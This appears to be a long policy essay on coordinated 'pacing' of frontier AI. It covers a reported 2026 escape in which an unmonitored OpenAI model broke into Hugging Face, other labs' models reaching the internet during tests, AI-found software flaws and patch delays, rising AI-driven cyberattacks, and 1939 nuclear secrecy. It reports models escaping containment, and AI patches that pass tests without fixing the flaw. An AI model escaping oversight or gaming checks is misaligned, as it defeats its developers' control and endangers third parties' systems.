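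OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had mainly monitored the activities it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, and Johnson adds Google to the list. ABC News found in mid-August that only OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test. In the other cases known by then, the developer had given the model internet access, either deliberately or by mistake. Anthropic had disclosed four incidents by 9 September. It said the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

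A company can evidently join an arrangement and still fail to contain its own models. Anthropic and OpenAI take part in more arrangements than any other developer, and Meta rejects coordinated pacing, yet all three had break-ins. The number of incidents each has disclosed is a poor guide to which is most careful, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more.

Restricted release doesn't address this danger, because it keeps a model away from outside users, and in these cases the developer was running the model itself. Longer testing before release could create more opportunities for such accidents unless developers secure the test environments first, which was the purpose of OpenAI's pauses.

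Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, instead called for open collaboration and broad access to AI for every defender, saying in a statement quoted by ABC News that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in openness because it distributes open-weight models. But it was also the victim, and defenders in its position may have to face a frontier model even if they don't have access to one.

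### What the pacing plan asks for

The campaign for pacing began before most of these incidents became public. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* was about automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, rather than about hacking. It did not ask any company to slow down yet.

Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. So did Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk. Meta's later refusal is therefore the company's position, which some of its senior researchers do not share. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

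In September, Amodei gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which made Amodei fear that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a personal forecast, and the essay's argument for pacing depends more on the speed of progress.

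The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from outside the company lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
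3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Huamani and Chan describe more and less ambitious versions of the third step. Amodei thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses is the most feasible. An agreement to test models for hacking and biological risks before release would be harder to reach, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

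By pacing, Amodei means that companies should keep developing models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 models could deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers could use the extra time to study these behaviors.

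Manton Reece's *Pacing the frontier* quotes Altman's reply in full. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, but he promised to match only the first step. He also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Musk and Hassabis promised nothing specific, although Hassabis had proposed a standards body in July to test frontier models across the industry. Siegler reports that other AI leaders endorsed that idea.

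| Step | Who has promised it | Who has only endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Musk, and Hassabis in general terms |
| Common standards and limits on pace | Nobody | Altman, Musk, and Hassabis in general terms |
| Agreement with authoritarian governments | Nobody | Musk, and Altman and Hassabis in general terms |

The two companies have therefore made separate, parallel promises, and each could withdraw its own. By 30 November Anthropic had evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company.

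The November essay turns the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Johnson describes two ways of pacing that Amodei would accept. The government could limit the computing power developers use for AI research, or block the training and release of a new model until the developer has suitable safeguards. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards a company for developing safeguards quickly. This fits the essay's rejection of a general pause, since a company with good safeguards could carry on.

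### Zuckerberg's case for each developer acting alone

Zuckerberg objects that careful companies don't need a pact because each can slow down on its own. He added that developers face "significant liability" if they cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He wrote of the Muse delay, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." He also wants companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards AI that improves itself.

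The record of 2026 supports this more strongly than advocates of pacing might like. Companies made every delay that year by their own choice, and OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work even though no agreement required it to. Zuckerberg's point about computing power also describes a form of pacing, since a company that devotes less computing power to automated research will probably advance more slowly.

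But the same record shows that a conscientious company can misjudge the danger. OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid breaking into Hugging Face, but it underestimated the model and so left it unmonitored. An incentive to be careful doesn't help when a company fails to see the risk. Other companies and outside evaluators might see it sooner, which is a reason to share information and admit evaluators even if each company sets its own pace.

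Liability has gaps too. It works best when victims can identify the company responsible and show that it was careless, as Hugging Face might be able to do. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never learn which one. In his November essay, Amodei supports keeping liability but says it is not enough on its own. Mowshowitz agrees, writing that "the incentives do not line up."

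Another argument against holding back is that slowing American companies helps foreign ones. Huamani and Chan report that the White House doesn't want the United States to lose its edge over China, and list President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. If an American company delays a release, foreign competitors may win customers, as Zhipu tried to do in June, but the company can continue its research and keep its technical lead. Slowing training would shrink that lead. Most of the delays in 2026 affected only releases or lasted only weeks, so they can't have reduced the lead by much.

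### Would pacing protect the companies that propose it?

Critics of Anthropic have long accused it of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, said Anthropic was pursuing this strategy by spreading fear. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) makes a similar charge against the September essay, calling "frontier" a word that "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat".

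The suspicion has a sound economic basis. If all companies slow down together, the leader stays ahead for longer. Safety rules can also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require of others. When Amodei published the essay, Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was winning the AI race.

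Some evidence counts against the charge that pacing is meant to protect Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's six-week delay restrains only Anthropic, and Altman and Musk also endorsed pacing, although a plan that only preserved Anthropic's lead would hurt their companies. The charge is more plausible if pacing benefits the leading developers as a group at the expense of smaller firms or publishers of open weights. Even then, a rule can help its author and still reduce the danger. If firms accept restraint only when it is profitable, the proposals they support will usually benefit them.

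Karpf, who has analysed technology executives' manifestos for years, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks the industry should not be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf's main doubt is about enforcement. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic can end its evaluators' access when it likes.

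Evaluators' pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn far less for similar work will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check, but if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in that company. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

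OpenAI's conduct in August gives Karpf some support. OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework and judged for itself whether Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced a rewrite of the framework 11 days after deciding that Astra might have reached that level. The rewrite may well make the rules stricter, as OpenAI says, but nobody outside the company could have stopped it from loosening them. Even so, OpenAI followed its rules when doing so was expensive.

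Amodei and Karpf disagree less than their tone suggests, since both want governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. They differ mainly on how much influence the companies should have over the rules. Until a law exists, voluntary evaluators can still find and report a problem, but they can't force the company to fix it.

### How much slowing can a lead pay for?

Amodei's answer to the worry about foreign rivals is that the members should slow down only as far as their lead allows. Some arithmetic shows how much time that would gain. Suppose the members are L months ahead of an outsider who continues at full speed, and they slow to a fraction s of their former speed. The outsider catches up after L / (1 − s) months. By then, the members are behind their original schedule by

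**(1 − s) × L / (1 − s) = L months**

Members gain the same amount of extra time whether they slow down or stop completely. If they have a six-month lead and stop, they gain six months before the outsider catches up. If they continue at half speed, they have 12 months, but they make six months' worth of progress in that time, so they still gain only six months.

In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. In hacking, the lead over open-weight developers is four to seven months, so members can't gain that much time by slowing down alone unless they let an outsider overtake them. They could if the outsider slowed down too. With a six-month lead and members at half speed, they would gain 12 months if the outsider ran at three-quarters of its normal speed. To gain 24 months, they would need the outsider to slow to about 63% of its normal speed. Export controls or better protection against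 distillation might slow it that much.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading members, have described their lead differently. Anthropic calls the democracies' lead in computing power "substantial". In April, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* predicted that frontier hacking ability would not stay with a few American developers for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. Both can be right, but OpenAI's prediction matters more for hacking. It proved correct in November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a five-month-old Anthropic model.

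Members can slow down even less if they also want to protect their business. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage, but that depends on which companies take part. In April, Meta's Muse Spark was about two months behind the closed frontier in general ability. If Meta continued at full speed with a gap like that, the others could slow down by only about two months in total before it caught up. Even if Meta were careful with its models, its competitors could find pacing too expensive.

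Amodei also argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Those treaties worked by limiting both sides, so the comparison fits an agreement with China but not a slowdown by democratic countries alone.

A larger lead would let a company slow down more, but the company has to race to get one. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can influence others more strongly but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes in a footnote. Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead encourages its competitors to race.

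## Can defenders use the time that restraint buys?

Defenders have used the time well when the organisation that found a flaw also owned the code, but badly when the repair depended on volunteers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers have so far released fixes for about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Outsiders are only four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, so they will probably match its current capabilities long before volunteers fix the remaining flaws.

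### From discovery to an installed repair

Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic, the model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity, and so run a fake banking site that looks genuine. Before the discovery could protect anyone, someone had to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it was, check that no fix already existed and report it privately to wolfSSL's maintainers. The maintainers then had to write a fix, make sure it broke nothing else and release it, which they have done. But wolfSSL is built into other companies' products, so each company must put the new version into its own update, and device owners must then install it. An old router whose maker has gone out of business will stay vulnerable for as long as it is in use.

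AI has sped up finding flaws much more than the other jobs. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, of which people had managed to check about 6,000.

Writing the repair takes time too. In May, Anthropic said that a flaw of high or critical severity took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because that figure can include only finished repairs, and maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send its reports more slowly.

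AI can find software flaws and write repairs for them, but the repairs are not yet reliable. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program does. Few repairs passed. The models often closed some routes and missed others, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the underlying mistake. Six hard cases are a poor guide to routine flaws, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, a repair that only looks complete is dangerous because people stop working on the flaw.

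Installing patches is often the slowest step. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were already using, and 107 days to patch the others. A bad update can stop a factory or a hospital, so companies test updates before installing them. Many also don't have a full list of the software they run, which slows patching further. The data date from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, and companies may have become faster since.

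### How much gets fixed before outsiders catch up?

A simple way to estimate this is to assume that defenders always fix the same proportion of the flaws that remain. If they fix half of them every h months, then after t months

**share fixed = 1 − (1/2)^(t/h)**

| Time defenders need to fix half | Fixed after 4 months | Fixed after 6 months | Fixed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 75% | 80% |
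| 6 months | 37% | 50% | 55% |
| 12 months | 21% | 29% | 33% |

With a six-month lag, defenders who fix half of the remaining known flaws every three months will have fixed 75% by the time outsiders catch up. Defenders who need twelve months to fix half will have fixed 29%. The slower defenders would need a 24-month lag to reach 75%, so working four times as fast would help them as much as 18 extra months of restraint. Members can't offer 18 extra months, and an extra month or two makes little difference in any row of the table.

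At the Moody's median speeds, which are close to the fast case, organisations would patch 77% of the flaws under attack and 69% of the others within six months. But Moody's counts from the day a flaw becomes public, while the six months of restraint begin earlier, when a member's model first finds flaws. If checking, reporting and writing the repair take three of those months, users have three left to install it. The share patched would then be 50% instead of 75% in the fast case, and 16% instead of 29% in the slow case.

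Real organisations also don't fix flaws at a constant rate. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports figures from the security firm Detectify on 1,293 companies, where 86% to 97% of open serious flaws were at least 90 days old. If flaws arrived steadily and companies fixed half of those still open every three months, only half of the open flaws would be that old. Companies seem to fix some flaws promptly and leave others for years.

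An attacker may also need only one unfixed flaw. If a company has ten flaws and a 75% chance of fixing each one in time, the chance that it fixes all ten is about 6%.

However, attackers never use most flaws. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset. A defender who could recognise that subset early could prevent most of the damage by fixing a small share of all flaws. The Moody's data suggest that organisations don't do this very well yet, since they patched flaws already under attack only 20 days sooner than the rest.

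Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit disclosed vulnerabilities differ widely. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, cites the security firm Rapid7 for the figure in the title. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation. Only 23% were confirmed as exploited within a week, and 47% took more than a year. Part of the difference is that Heaton had to use the date of confirmation, which may come long after the first attack. The two results also describe different risks. An organisation that patches after 87 days is too late to stop attackers who start at once, but its patch still protects it from those who try the same flaw a year later.

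### Thousands of finds, hundreds of repairs

The best results from Glasswing come from organisations that examined their own code. In May, after one month, Anthropic reported that its partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery network, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Customers of a separate Anthropic product, which uses the publicly available Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast because businesses were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

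The public can't check most of these figures. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, a company such as Microsoft or Cisco may find a flaw in its own software and repair it without telling anyone. Outsiders can follow only the open-source part of the programme, where Anthropic publishes running totals and a ledger. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details of the find that doesn't reveal them. If Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash.

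On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| What happened to the finds | Number |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a repair | 629 |

The rows don't form a strict sequence, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers sometimes ask for everything at once and sort it themselves. The other 1,862 reports went out after a check, far fewer than the 6,009 finds that the firms confirmed. Some of the difference is duplicates, but Anthropic says nobody has had time yet to report many of the confirmed flaws.

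The security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts far fewer repairs, with 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, only 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866 flaws and that reports of 193 more had not yet been sent. The ledger's other entries were 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn.

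The 217 and the 629 are both correct. According to KIberblick, the 629 are all the flaws for which maintainers have released a repair, and the 217 are those marked "fixed" in the ledger. The other 412 are probably repairs whose details Anthropic is still keeping private. They must be among the 4,866 flaws that VulnCheck counts as reported only, because 4,866 plus 217 is 5,083, almost exactly Anthropic's total of 5,087 reports. Anthropic's broader count also rose faster. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, quoted it as 421 in September, so maintainers released about 208 more repairs over the period in which VulnCheck counted 15.

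VulnCheck also misreads the growing number of duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic withholds them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a find that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The duplicates reflect poor bookkeeping and wasted some maintainers' time, but they don't show that anyone else found the flaws. Garrity has better evidence that others are finding the same flaws in the 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

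Even on the generous count, volunteer maintainers are falling behind. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97. Between then and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 650 more a month, while maintainers fixed about 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear their existing reports. If the reports had arrived evenly since April, a repaired share of 12% would mean that maintainers take about a year and a half to fix half of their outstanding flaws. That is slower than the slowest case in the earlier table, and it doesn't include the time users take to install the fixes. The estimate somewhat understates maintainers' speed, since some of the reports are wrong and need no repair.

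The share of reports that are wrong is disputed. Anthropic says 94.2% of finds were real, but that figure covers only those that outside firms checked, about 17% of the total, and it includes flaws that were already known or that the maintainer sees no reason to fix. The results were worse for curl, a data-transfer tool maintained by Daniel Stenberg. By VulnCheck's account, 19 of the 34 Anthropic reports that curl has published weren't vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still awaiting a verdict. But curl is only one program, and many people had already searched it for flaws, so it is probably an unfavourable case. Severity ratings are a more general problem. Among the flaws where Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% as serious, while maintainers had rated 51.3% as serious. A maintainer who can't trust the severity ratings has to read every report to find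 the urgent ones.

Checking flaws more thoroughly before reporting them seems to help get them fixed. KIberblick runs a small scanning project that has found 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects. It checks each flaw and includes proof in its report, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws. KIberblick has an interest in making its own method look good, and VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has an interest in criticising Anthropic's method. But if KIberblick's result holds at a larger scale, defenders would gain more from hiring people to check flaws than from running another scan.

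### How long can defenders keep a flaw secret?

Extra time helps defenders only while attackers don't know which flaws are being repaired. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is meant to provide that time. By convention, the finder of a flaw publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released within the 90 days. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic's policy allows 14 more days when a maintainer is close to finishing. If a maintainer releases a patch on day 80, users have until about day 125 to install it before the details are published. Even when everything goes to plan, the process can take about four months, which is the lower end of the outsiders' lag. Two older cases show how well such secrets are kept when many organisations share them.

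In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky discovered a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. An attacker could make DNS servers store false addresses, sending people who typed in their bank's name to a criminal's site. The flaw was in the design, and most DNS software had it. Sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March to plan a response, and the main suppliers released their patches together on 8 July.

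Most of the internet providers and companies that ran the servers learned of the problem only that day. Kaminsky asked other researchers to withhold the details for another month so that these operators could fix their servers. The details came out after 13 days, when one researcher guessed them in public and a security firm that Kaminsky had briefed then accidentally published its own explanation. Working attack code followed within days.

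The second case, Meltdown and Spectre, involved more companies and lasted longer. These were flaws in computer processors that let one program read another's data. Google's researchers told the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and the companies agreed to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018. Over the following months they brought in Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and leading Linux developers, among others. They left out many smaller cloud companies and some makers of operating systems. The US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws at the same time as the public.

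Linux developers work in the open, so people outside the group noticed them making large, hurried changes to the code that protects memory. Journalists worked out why, and the companies had to announce the flaws on 3 January, six days early. Companies inside the group had had seven months to prepare, while those outside had to start that week. Even seven months wasn't enough for everyone inside the group. Later in January, Intel told customers to stop installing one of its updates because it made computers restart unexpectedly.

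Both flaws stayed secret for months while the repair was private, but became known soon after outsiders could see it. AI makes the period after a repair becomes visible more dangerous, because an attacker with a good model no longer needs to wait for someone to publish the details by accident. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, well before the public patch. Epoch AI showed in October that published repairs can also help attackers before users have updated.

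Glasswing takes its form from these embargoes, but it shares a general capability rather than a secret about one flaw. Such a secret loses its value once users have installed the repair, and the finder knows roughly whom to tell because only certain companies make the affected software. Almost any organisation that writes code could use Mythos Preview, so there is no obvious list of recipients, and new code keeps bringing new flaws, so the work has no end date. The recipients are also a greater risk, because a dishonest one could look for flaws in anyone's systems, whereas a dishonest member of the DNS group could have leaked one flaw.

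The older embargoes ended because people talked or guessed. Even if every Glasswing partner had kept every secret, outsiders would still have caught up by training their own models, as Moonshot did by November. Anthropic has one advantage over Kaminsky in that it can revoke a partner's access to the model. But it can't take back what the partner has already found, and each of those thousands of vulnerabilities needs its own small embargo.

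### Who gets early access to the defence?

In early June, Chatham House described who had access to Mythos Preview. Most of Glasswing's named partners were American. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access. Anthropic had offered access to the European Union after talks and had reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Most other governments and central banks had no access. Anthropic's expansion that month added organisations in more than 15 countries. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October the company merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and now offers three levels of access.

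Chatham House is most concerned about middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier developer. Such a country could offer an American or Chinese company data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access to its models. Chatham House doubts that this would guarantee the country access to the best models in a crisis, and warns that most governments could come to depend on American firms for their security.

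Lack of access does less harm where countries use the same software as those with access. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a ministry in Nairobi gets the same update as one in Washington. Anthropic's open-source scans have also helped some countries without access. One of the flaws listed on its dashboard was in DHIS2, an information system used by health ministries in many poorer countries. Countries without access are worst off where they depend on software that nobody inside the programme owns or scans, such as a national tax system or the controls of a local water company. They also can't test how well their own networks would withstand attacks by the model.

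Small firms are in a similar position. A dental practice has no use for Mythos Preview, because it doesn't write software. It needs its suppliers to issue patches and someone to install them. Small firms with their own code have more reason to want access. All small firms face a growing risk. Moody's analysts cited by Poireault say AI makes attacks cheap enough that smaller companies become worthwhile targets. Some firms may also complain that a competitor received the model first, which raises antitrust questions.

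Open-source maintainers, by contrast, complain that they receive too many reports. The Atlantic Council reports that curl's security reports have doubled in a year and that the volume is pushing maintainers to the edge of their capacity. Anthropic's new scanning service is free and voluntary and uses the company's strongest models to search for flaws, but maintainers who take the unchecked results have to sort through them themselves. According to KIberblick, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public since 26 October. Attackers can now read about those flaws as soon as maintainers can, so overload has removed the private period that coordinated disclosure is supposed to provide.

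Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. In June, it wrote that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the repairs to users. It has also joined a project that helps maintainers process reports. But maintainers lack paid hours for this work, and the largest sum Anthropic has promised Glasswing, up to $100 million, consists of credits for using the model, which mostly lead to more flaws being found.

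Defenders outside the programme can still use weaker models. Anthropic says that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws, although they miss the most sophisticated ones. An open-weight model helps maintainers as much as criminals, and neither has to apply for access. This is the strongest practical argument for models from firms that stay outside coordination, but it is weakened by the fact that finding flaws is not what holds defenders back.

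### Attacks in autumn 2026

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), still expected a sharp increase in attacks because attackers could now exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale. Experts had seen suppliers fix far more flaws than before, with more than a thousand patches in the Linux kernel in one month, but had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

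Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, summarised in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were using software, originally built for authorised security tests, that lets AI agents carry out an intrusion. They combined it with cheap, capable open models or with closed models, buying access from illegal resellers. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The agents worked faster and more thoroughly than people and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which for now makes them easy to detect.

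Part of this account supports the weakest-link argument, since attackers did turn to models that anyone can download. But the NCSC named illegal resellers alongside open models and didn't say how many attacks involved each. Those resellers may well be selling access to a member's own model. The timing is also inconclusive. The rise began in September, shortly after Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in August, but the attack tools were spreading in the same period. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, too late to have started the rise.

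The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools didn't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. If so, most of these attacks didn't need a model like Mythos Preview, and withholding one couldn't have stopped them. Restraint by frontier developers is meant to prevent more advanced attacks, in which a model finds unknown flaws in well-defended systems. The NCSC reported no such attacks, which could mean either that restraint worked or that attackers haven't needed new flaws while so many old ones remain unfixed.

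On 1 December, the NCSC told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models had changed the risks they face. Four days later, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026). Both agencies indicate that the threat is growing, but their warnings are weaker evidence than a count of attacks. Victims and investigators are also looking harder for AI than they were a year ago, so some of the apparent increase may come from recognising its use more often.

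Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. The share may still rise, because attackers often begin to use a flaw months or years after its publication. Nobody records which model an attacker used, so the share doesn't show whether attackers worked with Kimi, with Claude or without AI.

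Attackers have exploited an even smaller share of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to the company and knows of attacks on two of them, or 0.45%. At the general rate, attackers would have exploited about six. VulnCheck sees this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. However, successful early repair would also produce a low number, and most of these flaws are only a few months old.

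Investigators can sometimes identify the model an attacker used. In the break-ins OALABS Research investigated, the hacker got help from models made by two members, Anthropic and OpenAI, not from an outsider's model.

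## What happened when earlier efforts at restraint left someone outside?

An outsider undid everyone else's restraint in some earlier cases and hardly mattered in others. In April 1939, physicists were trying to keep sensitive results about nuclear chain reactions out of print, but a single French laboratory published its own and ended the effort. In 1960, France tested its first atomic bomb while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were observing a pause in testing, yet the pause lasted another 18 months. The outcomes differed mostly because the 1939 paper gave the French results to anyone who read it, while the 1960 test did not give other countries the bomb.

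### Nuclear fission, 1939–1942

A uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, releasing energy. After scientists discovered this process, fission, in December 1938, they urgently wanted to know whether each split also releases new neutrons. If it releases more than one, those neutrons can split other nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to New York, wanted to keep Nazi Germany from learning whether fission releases neutrons. On 2 February 1939 he warned Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led the main French group, of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". But he asked for nothing definite and said only that a cable might follow. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about Columbia's fission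 work and did not mention secrecy. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the French learned from this letter that they had a competitor. They heard nothing more from Szilard for weeks, assumed that the idea of secrecy had been dropped, and in March published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing, and after some argument their group asked the *Physical Review* to hold back its papers. The exact number of neutrons per fission now mattered most, and nobody had yet published it. On 31 March Szilard's circle cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that the date proved who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival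 group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that the plan would work, which left only the French outside it.

The French refused the proposal in early April. According to Weart, Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and thought a bomb was many years away. The French also needed to publish first to win money for work on nuclear power, and could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. They might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. An American press release had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the French discovery. That group had seen other neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction. The French cable cited the report as a reason the proposal came too late.

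Later that month Joliot wrote to Szilard that he supported an agreement in principle, but that it would work only if every laboratory able to study the question joined. This was the weakest-link argument, 44 years before Hirshleifer's paper. It was partly self-fulfilling, because Joliot's was the main laboratory that hadn't joined.

Szilard wanted Columbia to stay silent anyway. He expected the French to give in eventually, because Columbia would be able to read Joliot's results while Joliot couldn't read Columbia's. Fermi disagreed, and George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, so Columbia published. On 22 April the French reported between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. The British physicist George Thomson warned the government in London,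 two sets of German scientists wrote separately to ministries in Berlin, and official research began in both countries.

A second attempt, in 1940, succeeded. By then scientists in the countries at war had stopped publishing on fission, but Americans had not. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without any government order. Germany's defeat of France had changed many minds. Breit also reduced what physicists gave up by holding papers back. He promised that the papers would eventually be published with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Szilard had earlier suggested paying young physicists who gave up a publication.

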